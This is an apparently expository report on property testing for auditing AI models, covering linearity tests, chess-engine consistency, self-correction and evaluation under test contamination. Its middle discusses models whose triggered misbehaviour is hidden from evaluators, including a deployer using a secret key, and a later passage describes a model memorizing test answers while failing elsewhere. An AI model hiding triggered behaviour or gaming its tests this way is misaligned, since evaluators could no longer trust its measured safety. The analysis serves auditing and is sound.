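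A rule's structure can also reduce the number of queries by smaller factors. *The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing* (2025) deals with rules that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check by reading a string from left to right. For one such rule, it describes an adaptive tester that needs on the order of 1/ε queries, whereas non-adaptive testers with one-sided error need more by a factor of order log(1/ε). For other rules, plain sampling is optimal up to a constant factor. For example, *Testing versus estimation of graph properties, revisited* (2023) notes that a tester can check whether a network has no links by looking at about 1/ε random pairs of points.

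Local checks have the same limit. Suppose a check makes k queries, each uniformly distributed on its own, and the model differs from the nearest function that obeys the rule on a share ε of inputs. If none of the queries falls on one of those inputs, the answers match that function and the check passes. The violation rate of the check is therefore at most kε. A good rule can make the violation rate a few times ε, but if one output in a million is wrong, a check with three queries fails at most three times in a million.

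### What testing implies about risk in use

Finding a violation is a different task from estimating how much harm a model will do. Srivastava studies harm estimation for a model that behaves normally except on trigger inputs, which make up a share δ of the test distribution and a share p of the deployment distribution. Losses run from 0 to 1, and the loss gap L is the difference between the model's average loss on trigger inputs and on other inputs. Srivastava writes ε for what this report calls δ, and δ for what it calls p.

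| Evaluator | Bound as published | Bound in this notation |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: receives m random test inputs | (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ | (pL/4)(1 − δ)ᵐ |
| Adaptive: chooses m inputs | (εL/4)(1 − mε) | (δL/4)(1 − mδ) |

Each bound is a lower limit on the expected error in estimating deployment risk, even with the best possible estimator, for the model in the class that is hardest to evaluate.

To prove the passive bound, Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only on trigger inputs. Their risks in deployment differ by at least pL. With probability at least (1 − δ)ᵐ, the test contains no trigger input. The evaluator then sees the same answers from either model, and no single estimate can be close to both risks.

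One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads, then sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose 0.1% of test drives and all of the owner's drives are in snow, and the car's failure rate in snow would be 20 percentage points higher if it handled snow badly. After 100 test drives, the expected error in the estimated failure rate is at least 4.5 percentage points for at least one of two cars, one that handles snow well and one that doesn't. After 3,000 drives, the bound falls to 0.25 points. A tester who can choose the conditions could avoid the problem by driving in snow on purpose, but a passive evaluator can't. The passive bound therefore mainly shows the risk of testing on the wrong distribution.

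The adaptive bound allows the evaluator to choose any inputs, but it is much weaker. With the same numbers and 100 queries, it is 0.0045 percentage points, a thousand times smaller. The deployment share p is not in the formula because the trigger set in the proof is random. A random set with density δ makes up, on average, a share δ of every distribution, including the deployment distribution, so the two models differ in risk by only δL on average. An evaluator who declared every model safe without testing it would be off by no more than that on average. Whoever controls the deployment needs some secret information, such as a cryptographic key, to make triggers common in use and still keep an evaluator who can query any input from finding them.

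The proof of the adaptive bound also contains a slip. It assumes that because the safe and unsafe models were equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely after the evaluator finds nothing. But only the unsafe model can fail the checks, so finding nothing makes the safe model more likely. If the evaluator had a one-in-eight chance of detecting the unsafe model, the odds are now 8 to 7 in favour of the safe one.

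The bound still holds after this correction if W, the share of deployment inputs that the evaluator has queried, is at most 1/2. A more careful calculation, with one more random coefficient in the polynomial, gives an expected error of at least (δL/2)(1 − mδ)(1 − W), which is no smaller than the published bound under that condition. In a large input space W is usually tiny. Without the condition the theorem can fail. For example, if every user sends the same input and the evaluator queries it, the evaluator knows the risk exactly.

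### Rare violations in a strong chess engine

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues measured rare violations in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They let it search 400 positions, or nodes, for each evaluation, enough to play better than any human. The engine's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.25 means the chance of winning differs by 12.5 percentage points.

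Fluri and colleagues used four rules. Swapping the two sides' set-ups (mirroring) should not change the evaluation for the player to move. Playing the only legal move should not change the evaluation either, after adjusting for the change of player. Playing the engine's own recommended move should change it very little. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference. To test this last rule, they generated 200,000 random positions with four non-pawn pieces on each side and took the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections. For the other rules, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games.

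| Rule | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

For mirroring, a difference above 0.25 occurred in about 0.01% of positions, or roughly 40 of the 400,000. To have a 95% chance of finding one, an auditor would need to check about 30,000 positions, using about 60,000 evaluations. Because the published rate is rounded, the actual number could be between 20,000 and 60,000 positions. Finding a difference above 0.05 would take only about 750 positions. None of the 400,000 mirrored positions differed by more than 0.75, so the rate of such failures is below about one in 130,000, with 95% confidence.

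Stronger engines are harder to audit. When Fluri and colleagues raised the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes, violations of the recommended-move rule became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. They did not report the same comparison for mirroring. If mirroring failures became rarer by the same factor, an auditor would need between 90,000 and 200,000 positions instead of 30,000. Each evaluation would also take eight times as much search, so the total computation would rise by a factor of about 24 to 53.

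Engines of similar playing strength can have different violation rates. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, another leading engine, with its search set so that it played about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network gave mirrored positions evaluations more than 0.25 apart in 4.7% of cases. At that rate, 64 positions would be enough. Stockfish's rate differs from Leela's partly because its evaluation scale reaches certain victory sooner, which exaggerates large differences.

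Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that a later replication found Stockfish much more consistent with deeper searches, and that for each position there was a depth beyond which the transformations stopped changing the evaluation. They themselves tested six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pairs of pawnless positions, each pair consisting of a position and its 180° rotation. No model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other on more than 10.6% of pairs, and many of the failures occurred because the model wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. Checking two random pairs would have found an inconsistency in any of these models with a probability of about 99%. Random search needs many checks only when a model is good at the task.

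### When guided search does better

Fluri and colleagues also tried to find failures faster with a genetic algorithm, a search modeled on breeding. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180°. It then kept the high scorers, exchanged pieces between pairs of them, made small random changes, and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting over. The algorithm used only the engine's outputs. Like the random search it was compared with, it examined 50,000 positions, with 1,600 nodes for each evaluation.

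| Difference in evaluation | Random search | Genetic search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

In its first run, the genetic search found roughly 45 positions with differences above 0.75, compared with roughly 5 for random search. Another run found a difference above 1, which random search never did. However, the genetic search found fewer small failures. Its percentages are not violation rates, because it keeps searching near positions that already scored well, and many of its finds may be variations on one weakness.

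This is consistent with the lower bound. In the hidden-set construction, every answer before the first hit is normal, so nothing guides the auditor's search. But Leela's evaluations changed by different amounts on different boards, and boards with moderate differences were useful starting points for finding large ones. A lower bound of this kind guarantees that every procedure fails on some function, but it does not imply that the model under audit is such a function. Srivastava makes the same point about the safety bounds.

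Information from inside a model can help even more. Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts whether a legal case involves a human-rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. When they paraphrased the fact with the highest attention weight in the model, half of the predictions of "no violation" flipped.

Recent methods for language models use similar clues, often to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular harmful output. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many partial answers and repeatedly shift sampling towards those that look most likely to end in the rare output, judging by the model's internal activity. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*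 (2026) instead uses importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often and then corrects for the alteration.

Splitting a rare event into a series of more likely steps can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and writes each small probability as a product of larger ones over rising levels of a score. Suppose an event has probability one in a million and reaching it takes six levels, where a sample that has reached one level has a 1/10 chance of reaching the next. At a thousand samples per level, the method uses 6,000 samples, while plain sampling needs three million for a 95% chance of seeing the event once. The method needs a score that rises as samples get closer to the event.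 Without one, guided search can fail. The same paper reports that an existing method, which searches for inputs that trigger the output, often finds none for the rarest targets and so estimates their probability as zero.

Guided search can also target violations directly. A model can be accurate on most steps and still make an invalid one, so *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) constructs valid sequences designed to make a model continue with an invalid step.

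A guided search that finds no violations is much weaker evidence that violations are rare than the same number of clean random checks. After 30,000 clean random checks, an auditor can put the violation rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence, whatever pattern the violations follow. A genetic search with 30,000 clean steps gives no such bound, because it may have missed the part of the input space where violations occur. An auditor with enough queries for both should therefore set aside a fixed number of random checks to bound the rate and use the rest to search for violations.

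## Testing linearity with three queries at a time

Random search takes about 1/δ checks, and as the loan example showed, the violation rate δ can be much smaller than the distance ε. For some rules, though, every function at distance ε fails at least a share ε of suitably chosen random checks. The best-known example is linearity, which a tester can check with three queries at a time, without knowing the correct outputs. The total number of queries does not depend on the size of the input space.

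### The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test

Let f be a function that takes a string of n bits and outputs one bit. We add two strings position by position without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. For example, 0110 + 1100 = 1010. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of strings x and y.

Every string is a sum of strings that contain a single 1, so a linear function's outputs on those n strings determine all its other outputs. Each linear function therefore has a set S of positions such that it outputs 1 exactly when the input has an odd number of 1s in those positions. This function is called the parity on S.

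Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test repeats the following check:

1. Draw two strings x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f at x, y and x + y.
3. Reject f if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).

A linear function always passes, so the test has one-sided error. A nonlinear function may pass some checks. For example, the AND of two bits outputs 1 only on the input 11. It differs on one input in four from the linear function that always outputs 0, so its distance from linear is 1/4. The check fails when exactly one of x, y and x + y is 11, which happens for 6 of the 16 possible choices of x and y, giving a violation rate of 3/8.

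### Why a function far from linear fails often

Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that a function at distance ε from linear fails the check with probability at least ε. Their proof uses Fourier analysis, which here means writing a function as a weighted sum of parities. O'Donnell (2012) gives a short version of the proof in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*.

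The first step is to replace the outputs 0 and 1 with 1 and −1, by setting h(x) = (−1)^f(x). The check passes when h(x)h(y)h(x + y) is 1 and fails when it is −1, so

violation rate = ½ − ½ × (average of h(x)h(y)h(x + y)).

Let χ_S be the parity on S, rewritten in the same way. The product of two different parities is another parity, which is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is 0. The product of a parity with itself is always 1. The 2ⁿ parities are therefore perpendicular unit vectors in a space of 2ⁿ dimensions, and any function h is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way:

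h(x) = Σ ĥ(S) χ_S(x), summing over all sets S.

This is the Fourier expansion of h. The weight ĥ(S), called a Fourier coefficient, is the average of h(x)χ_S(x). It equals the share of inputs on which f agrees with the parity on S minus the share on which it disagrees. This is 1 minus twice the distance between f and that parity. The squares of the coefficients add up to the average of h(x)², which is 1.

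Next, substitute the expansion into h(x)h(y)h(x + y) and multiply out. Each term contains three coefficients, ĥ(S)ĥ(T)ĥ(U), multiplied by the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(y)χ_U(x + y). Since χ_U(x + y) = χ_U(x)χ_U(y), and x and y are independent, this average is the average of χ_S(x)χ_U(x) times the average of χ_T(y)χ_U(y). That is 1 if S, T and U are the same set and 0 otherwise, so only the cubes remain:

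average of h(x)h(y)h(x + y) = Σ ĥ(S)³.

If f is at distance ε from linear, no parity is closer to it than ε, so no coefficient is larger than 1 − 2ε. The squares of the coefficients sum to 1, so their cubes sum to at most 1 − 2ε. The violation rate is therefore at least ½ − ½(1 − 2ε) = ε.

For the AND function, the four coefficients are ½, ½, ½ and −½. Their squares add up to 1 and their cubes to ¼, which gives a violation rate of 3/8, the same as the direct count.

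### The sharper bound and the number of queries

For small distances, the true violation rate is almost three times as high as this bound. Let D be the set of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function. That linear function passes every check, so f fails exactly when an odd number of the three queries fall in D. Each query falls in D with probability ε, and any two of them are independent. If s is the probability that all three fall in D, then x alone does so with probability ε − 2ε² + s, and the same is true of y and of x + y. Adding the case in which all three do gives

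violation rate = 3ε − 6ε² + 4s.

The violation rate is therefore at least 3ε − 6ε². Bellare and colleagues show that some functions meet this bound exactly at distances up to 5/16. One such function, at distance 5/16, takes four bits and outputs 1 only on 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 and 1111. It fails 45/128 of checks, or about 35%. The AND function fails 37.5% at the smaller distance of 1/4, so a higher violation rate does not always mean a larger distance.

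When the distance ε exceeds 5/16, the bound 3ε − 6ε² becomes weak, and it reaches zero at ε = 1/2. Bellare and colleagues proved that the violation rate is at least 45/128 for distances above 5/16, and at least ε once ε exceeds 45/128. *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)*, by Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie, improved the bound of ε by about one ten-millionth at ε = 0.4.

At ε = 0.001, the violation rate is at least 0.2994%, so an auditor needs 1,000 triples, or 3,000 queries, for a 95% chance of finding a violation. This number is the same whether the input has 40 bits or 40,000. With only the simpler bound of ε, the auditor would have to plan for about 9,000 queries.

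3,000 queries is close to the minimum. Finding errors that fall at random on 0.1% of inputs takes 2,995 queries even when the correct answer to every input is known, and the linearity test needs practically the same number without that knowledge. Adaptive queries do not help. *Lower bounds for adaptive linearity tests* (2008) cites a theorem that any adaptive linearity test that never rejects a linear function can be converted into a non-adaptive test that is just as good and makes the same number of queries.

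When n is small, an auditor can instead query the n strings that contain a single 1. The answers determine the only linear function f could be, and the auditor can then compare f with that function on random inputs. For 40 bits this takes 40 + 2,995 queries, about as many as the linearity test, and it also identifies the function. For a million bits, the first step would take a million queries.

### Robust rules and uniform queries

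The test works partly because the rule is robust, meaning that a function that passes most of the local checks must be close to one that passes all of them. It is easy to show the converse, that a function close to linear passes most of the checks. If f differs from a linear function on a share ε of inputs, at most a share 3ε of the triples include one of those inputs, and f passes the check on every other triple. Robustness is harder to prove, and it depends on the choice of checks as well as on the rule.

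One could check linearity by choosing a random string e that contains a single 1 and testing whether f(x) + f(e) = f(x + e). A function passes all of these checks if and only if it is linear. But the majority function on 1,001 bits outputs 0 on every string with a single 1, so it fails the check only when changing one bit changes the majority. By a formula that O'Donnell gives, this happens for about 2.5% of inputs. The function's distance from linear is nearly 49%, and it fails the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld check at least that often. With more bits, majority fails the single-bit check even less often, while its distance from linear approaches 50%.

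The test also relies on each query being uniformly random on its own. Although x + y depends on x and y, it is equally likely to be any string. Each query therefore has the same chance ε of landing on an error, wherever the errors are. This property makes it possible to correct a wrong answer using the answers to other random queries.

Both properties depend on the uniform distribution. If an auditor draws x and y from recent user requests, x + y will usually look nothing like a request. The test can still find violations, but the proof no longer applies, and passing gives little information about errors on the inputs that users send.

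### Polynomials of higher degree

A similar test works for polynomials. Over bits, a polynomial of degree d is a sum of products of at most d bits each. For example, x₁x₂ + x₃ has degree 2. Linear functions are the polynomials of degree at most 1 that have no constant term.

The test works because taking a difference lowers a polynomial's degree. If y is a fixed string, f(x + y) + f(x) has a lower degree in x than f, or is 0 if f is constant. For f = x₁x₂, the sum is x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + y₁y₂, which has degree 1. Taking d + 1 such differences reduces any polynomial of degree d to 0. The tester therefore draws a random starting string and d + 1 other random strings, adds the sum of each subset of the others (including the empty one) to the starting string, and queries f at each result. It rejects f if the 2^(d+1) outputs add up to 1.

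Any two of these queries are independent, so the argument behind the sharper linearity bound also applies here. A check with k queries fails with probability at least kε − k(k − 1)ε². The table shows the number of queries needed, based on this bound, for 95% detection when exactly 0.1% of outputs differ from the nearest polynomial of the given degree.

| Rule | Queries in each check | Checks | Total queries |
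|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Degree at most 1 | 4 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Degree at most 2 | 8 | 376 | 3,008 |
| Degree at most 3 | 16 | 189 | 3,024 |
| Degree at most 5 | 64 | 49 | 3,136 |

The total hardly changes because a check with more queries is more likely to include an error. However, the bound becomes useless once a check is likely to include several errors, since an even number of errors cancel out. A tester also has to reject functions much further from the rule, which requires a different theorem. An earlier analysis guaranteed only that functions at a constant distance fail a check with probability of order 1/(d2ᵈ). In *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes*, Bhattacharyya, Kopparty and colleagues (2010) proved that the failure probability is at least a constant that is the same for every degree, even for functions whose distance is only of order 1/2ᵈ. Depending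 on that constant, a tester may need more checks than the table gives.

The number of queries still grows exponentially with the degree, and a single check for degree 20 takes over two million. Testing polynomials over a large number system, such as the integers modulo a large prime, takes far fewer. On the inputs x, x + y, x + 2y and so on, a polynomial of degree d becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in a single variable. Any d + 1 of its values determine the next one, so a check takes d + 2 queries, or 22 for degree 20. Rubinfeld and Sudan's tests from the 1990s use this idea. It doesn't work over bits, where x + 2y equals x.

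### Which rules for AI models have this structure

To use such a test, an auditor must be able to combine random inputs into another random input whose correct output follows from theirs. Many arithmetic tasks allow this. Suppose a model must multiply a six-digit number by 37 and give the last six digits of the result. This function is linear if sums also keep only their last six digits. The bound 3ε − 6ε² holds for this kind of arithmetic too, and functions at distance 1/4 or more fail at least 2/9 of checks. At ε = 0.001, 1,000 triples are again enough.

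A function that does approximate arithmetic can fail linearity checks less often than its distance from linearity suggests. Bellare and colleagues describe Coppersmith's example of a function that rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3, using arithmetic modulo a multiple of 3. It fails only 2/9 of checks, although two-thirds of its outputs would have to change to make it linear. Even so, 12 checks would find a violation with 95% probability.

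Testing ordinary multiplication, with all the digits kept, needs a small adjustment because the sum of two n-digit numbers can have n + 1 digits. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2015), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, solve this for binary numbers, and the same method works in decimal. Suppose an auditor is testing multiplication by 37 on three-digit numbers and draws 412 and 958 at random. Since 958 is larger than 412, the auditor adds 1,000 to 412 and splits the result, 1,412, into 958 + 454. The model's answers for 958 and 454 should then add up to its answer for 412 plus 37,000. The auditor gets 37,000 by appending three zeros to 37, so the check requires no hard multiplication.

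Their tester also checks pairs that add up to a round number, such as 412 and 588, whose answers should add up to 37,000. If wrong answers are more often too high than too low, or the reverse, these pairs reveal it. Otherwise, the errors are roughly balanced, and Devadas and Rubinfeld show that the three-number checks are then likely to fail. The number of queries grows as 1/ε and does not depend on the number of digits. For ε = 1/8, they calculate that the tester rejects a bad program with probability at least 3/4 using 96 pairs and about 709 triples, or roughly 2,300 queries. This is more than the best tests need, because Devadas and Rubinfeld chose a simple proof over small constants.

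The method also works for functions of several numbers. For example, if a model quotes undiscounted totals for orders from a catalogue of 500 products, the total for two orders combined should equal the sum of their separate totals. When the price of each product is given, the number of queries does not depend on the size of the catalogue.

Most consistency rules that auditors apply to language models do not have this structure. The negation rule puts questions in pairs, and the paraphrase rule puts them in small groups. The answers in one group do not constrain the answers in any other, so a model can be consistent on every question about football but inconsistent on every question about elections.

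Testing these rules takes almost exactly as many queries as testing linearity. If a share δ of negation pairs are inconsistent, changing one answer in each of those pairs repairs the model, so the distance is δ/2. To detect a distance of 0.1% with 95% probability, an auditor needs 1,497 pairs, or 2,994 queries.

An auditor learns more when a model passes the linearity test than when it passes a test of the negation rule. A model that is close to linear agrees almost everywhere with a single linear function, and any two different linear functions of bits differ on exactly half of all inputs. If a model is within 0.1% of a linear function other than the correct one, it gives the wrong answer to at least 49.9% of questions, so the chance that it gets ten random questions right is at most about 0.1%. Ten random questions with known answers are therefore enough to check that a nearly linear model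 is right nearly everywhere. For a model that obeys the negation rule, ten known answers check only ten pairs of a question and its negation, and the model could still be wrong about all the others.

Some probability rules connect many questions but do not allow uniform queries. If exactly one of n outcomes will happen, the probability of any set of outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities, so n numbers determine 2ⁿ forecasts. An auditor could draw two sets that do not overlap and check whether their forecasts add up to the forecast for the combined set. But if both sets were uniformly random, each outcome would be in each set with probability 1/2. Since no outcome can be in both, every outcome would always be in the combined set. The combined set would then not be uniformly random, so the proof for linearity does not carry over to this rule.

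### Degree and sparsity tests for transformers

Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use property testing to measure how complicated a function is for a transformer to learn. They consider the function's degree, the size of the largest set S in its Fourier expansion, and its sparsity, the number of parities in the expansion. They trained small transformers on 8,192 random strings of 20 bits. The gap between performance on training strings and on new ones grew faster than linearly with the degree, and more steeply when the function contained more parities.

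Applying this to an unknown function first requires finding its degree and sparsity. Calculating them exactly for 50 input bits would take 2⁵⁰ queries, about a quadrillion. Lintilhac and Shaikh therefore adapted two existing testers. Their degree tester checks whether some of the function's outputs predict another, as they would if the function were a polynomial of the supposed degree. Their sparsity tester fixes some of the input bits at random and calculates the full Fourier expansion over the remaining bits. It rejects the function if too much of the total squared weight lies outside the largest few coefficients.

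Lintilhac and Shaikh ran both testers on 160 randomly generated functions of 50 bits, with degrees from 1 to 5 and sparsities of 1, 7, 14 and 20. For each function, they raised the degree or sparsity being tested until the tester accepted. At ε = 0.001, the degree tester found the true degree of most functions within a few minutes, and the sparsity tester came close to the true sparsity. With larger values of ε, the estimates were too low, which is expected because a tester may accept a function within ε of a simpler one. An accepted value is therefore not a strict upper limit on the degree or sparsity, although they call it an upper bound.

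Ignoring constants, their formula gives about 140,000 queries for the sparsity test when the sparsity is 20 and ε and the failure probability are both 0.001. For the degree test, they give a number of queries proportional to the degree d, but the test they cite uses 2^(d+1) queries per check, or 64 at degree 5. With their failure probability of 0.0001, the total would be about 590,000 queries instead of 46,000.

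The cited test also measures a different kind of degree. The parity of 50 bits has degree 1 as a polynomial over bits but degree 50 in the Fourier expansion, so a test for one kind of degree can give the wrong answer for the other. Lintilhac and Shaikh report that they adapted the test to real-valued functions, and its estimates on their random functions were mostly right.

These experiments show that the testers can recover the complexity of functions whose complexity is already known, but not how well they work on trained transformers, whose errors may be spread over many small coefficients. The transformers in the study had only 20 input bits, so one could calculate their Fourier expansions exactly from about a million queries.

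Other researchers look for this kind of structure inside the network, using methods that need access to its weights and so don't work on a black-box model. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), three kinds of small network learned addition modulo a fixed number. In the weights that represent the input numbers, five Fourier frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the total squared weight in the transformer and about 75% in two simpler networks. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) develops testers that read a sample of a network's weights instead of querying the function.

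## Correcting answers and estimating error without fresh labels

When a model is close to linear, auditors can use its answers to random questions to work out the right answer to any particular question, even one the model always gets wrong. They can use this method to test the model on the inputs that users send and, in some cases, to estimate its error rate even when it may have trained on every question with a known answer.

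### Recovering an answer from random queries

Let f be a function at distance ε from a linear function g. To find g(x), a self-corrector draws a uniformly random input r, queries f at x + r and at r, and calculates f(x + r) − f(r). If f agrees with g at both inputs, the result is g(x + r) − g(r), which equals g(x). Each query is individually uniformly random, so f differs from g there with probability ε, and the probability that they differ at one or both queries is at most 2ε. The result is therefore g(x) with probability at least 1 − 2ε, for every x.

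Suppose a model multiplies six-digit numbers by 37, keeps the last six digits, and is wrong on 1% of inputs. For x = 123,456, it always outputs 567,862, which is wrong. An auditor draws a random number, r = 650,321, so x + r = 773,777. The model outputs 061,877 for r and 629,749 for x + r, and the difference is 567,872, the right answer. One attempt fails with probability at most 2%. The auditor can make five attempts, using ten queries, and take the most common result. That result can be wrong only if at least three attempts fail, and the probability of this is below 0.01%.

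Voting works whenever ε is below 1/4, because each attempt then succeeds more than half the time. However, the corrector recovers the nearest linear function, which may not be the correct one. If a model multiplies by 38 on 99% of inputs, the corrector returns 38x even where the model's answer was right.

The model must also be accurate on random inputs. A language model may reliably multiply the short, round numbers that people usually ask about but fail on random six-digit ones. Correction would then replace right answers with wrong ones.

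### Testing on the inputs that users send

For rules such as monotonicity, an unknown deployment distribution can make testing far more expensive. Linearity is an exception, because a self-corrector can use uniformly random queries to check an answer to any request. The tester has two stages:

1. Check random triples for linearity, and reject the model if any of them is a violation.
2. Draw requests x from the deployment distribution, draw a new uniform r for each, and reject the model if f(x) differs from f(x + r) − f(r).

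A linear model always passes. Suppose instead that the model's distance from linear is at least 1% under the deployment distribution. If its uniform distance is 5% or more, at least 13.5% of triples are violations, so testing 21 triples finds one with at least 95% probability. If its uniform distance is below 5%, each correction gives the value of the nearest linear function with probability at least 90%. The model differs from that function on at least 1% of requests, so each request in the second stage exposes a violation with probability at least 0.9%, and 332 requests are enough for 95% detection. The two stages use 1,059 queries in total, whatever the deployment distribution, and the auditor does not need to know any correct answers.

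*Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2019) gives a tester of this kind for functions of n real numbers. The tester draws r from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, because no uniform distribution covers all real numbers. Adding x to r would move the centre, so the queries would no longer have the same distribution. The tester therefore divides x by a whole number k that brings it within 1/50 of zero, where the shift changes the distribution by at most 1%. It then corrects the answer at x/k and multiplies it by k.

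Their tester uses on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) queries, regardless of n. It repeats each correction until it is almost certainly right, which adds the logarithmic factor. This repetition is unnecessary, because their proof shows that a single correction is right with probability at least 9/10. One correction per request therefore exposes a wrong answer with at least that probability, and a linear function still always passes.

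Fleming and Yoshida prove that a tester that cannot choose its queries, and sees f only at randomly drawn inputs, needs a number of them proportional to n. For a function of 10,000 real numbers, any answers to 10,000 random inputs fit some linear function, so those answers cannot show that the function is not linear. Their own tester counts any difference, however small, as an error, so a model that rounds its outputs could fail.

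### Evaluating a model that has seen the test

Evaluators normally measure how often a model's answers are right by grading it on questions it did not see in training. Developers now train large models on so much of the internet that evaluators often can't be sure the model hasn't seen the questions.

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what an evaluator can learn from a test when the developer may have used the whole test to build the model. The test consists of random inputs from the deployment distribution, with their correct answers. The evaluator sees the model's outputs only on the test, and must accurately estimate the model's error rate in deployment for every model the developer might have built.

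Talwar proves that this is possible only if a small set of inputs carries most of the probability. The proof compares two models on a test of k questions, whose inputs form the set U. Both models answer every question in U correctly, but on all other inputs one is always right and the other is always wrong. The evaluator sees identical outputs, so it has to give both models the same estimate. Their true error rates are 0 and w, where w is the probability that a deployment input lies outside U, so the estimate is off by at least w/2 for one of them.

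If the evaluator's expected error is at most e for every model, the average of w over random tests is at most 2e. Some test therefore has w ≤ 2e, which means that its inputs, at most k of them, carry at least 1 − 2e of the probability. For example, if no set of 1,000 questions accounts for more than 20% of requests, any estimate based on a 1,000-question test has an expected error of at least 40 percentage points for one of the two models. For other scores, if a bad output always scores at least τ worse than a good one, the same argument gives a bound of 2e/τ.

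Evaluation is possible when a few inputs make up most of the use, though it can take a very large test. Talwar's evaluator grades the inputs it has seen and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose 100 questions make up 95% of the requests to a transit company's chatbot. For an estimate within 11 percentage points with 95% confidence, the published formula gives about two million labelled requests, while about 150 would be enough if the developer had not seen the test. A developer who has seen it can place the errors on questions that happen to be rarer in the test than in use. In the worst case, the test must grow in proportion to the number of common questions.

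The evaluator could avoid most of this labeling by using fresh requests whose right answers are not known. They could grade the model once on each of the 100 common questions, then draw about 4,600 recent requests and count how many ask a question that the model got wrong. With 95% confidence, this estimates the share of all requests that ask a common question the model gets wrong to within two percentage points. Only the model's accuracy on the 5% of requests that ask something else would remain unknown.

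Whether real inputs are concentrated enough depends on the task. In a collection of Reddit posts that Talwar cites, 10,000 words account for nearly 93% of all word occurrences, so an evaluator could test a system that reads single words aloud. The paper also cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 kinds of task. That finding is much weaker evidence, because prompts of the same kind are still different inputs, and a model can answer one correctly and fail on another.

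Talwar shows that an evaluator can estimate how concentrated the inputs are from the test itself, by finding the most frequent inputs in one part of the test and measuring how much of another part they cover. The evaluator can then give an upper bound on the error rate that holds with high probability for any distribution, although the bound may be close to 100% when inputs rarely repeat.

The impossibility proof relies on an extreme model that has memorized the test and fails on everything else. Talwar leaves open whether some restriction on developers that an evaluator could verify would rule out such models. In practice, image classifiers scored noticeably lower on fresh images than on long-used benchmarks, but their ranking stayed largely the same. A test that leaked into training can therefore still help compare models, but it may give an error rate that is far too low.

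### Matching every label and still being wrong

Suppose the evaluator can also query the model on other inputs and draw fresh, unlabeled inputs from the deployment distribution. This helps if the correct function is known to belong to a limited class, such as the linear functions. A natural plan is to check that the model is close to some function in the class and matches every known answer.

Talwar gives an example in which this plan fails. The model agrees with the correct function on the labelled inputs and with a different function from the same class on every other input. Suppose the task is to multiply by 37, keeping six digits, and the developer has seen a test of 100 nonzero numbers. The model multiplies those 100 numbers by 37 and all others by 38. It answers every test question correctly, and its distance from linear is only 0.01%, so 100 random linearity checks would probably find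 no violation. Yet it is wrong on 999,899 of the million possible inputs, which is all of them except the 100 test numbers and zero.

Random questions with known answers would reveal this model's error only if the model had not memorized them. The evaluator can avoid this limitation by comparing the known answers with the self-corrected outputs instead of the model's direct ones. For a test question x, the corrector queries x + r and r, which are almost never among the 100 memorized numbers. It therefore returns 38x, which contradicts the known answer of 37x.

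The evaluator still needs enough labels to identify the correct function. If two functions in the class fit all the labels, a developer who knows only those labels can pick one of them at random. The model then satisfies the rule, and further queries cannshow whether it is the right function. Identifying a parity of 40 bits requires at least 40 labels. With 50 random labelled strings, the chance that any of the roughly 2⁴⁰ wrong parities fits every label is at most 2⁴⁰/2⁵⁰, or about 0.1%.

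To fully evaluate a model that should compute a 40-bit parity, the evaluator runs the linearity test, then checks that the corrected outputs match all 50 labels, which can be old and public. The corrector can then supply right answers for fresh inputs, and the evaluator can grade the model's direct outputs against them.

Talwar generalizes this to any class C with a suitable self-corrector. The corrected function g must belong to C, each of the corrector's queries must follow the deployment distribution, and g must differ from the model at most a fixed number of times as often as the nearest function in C does. The evaluator measures two quantities:

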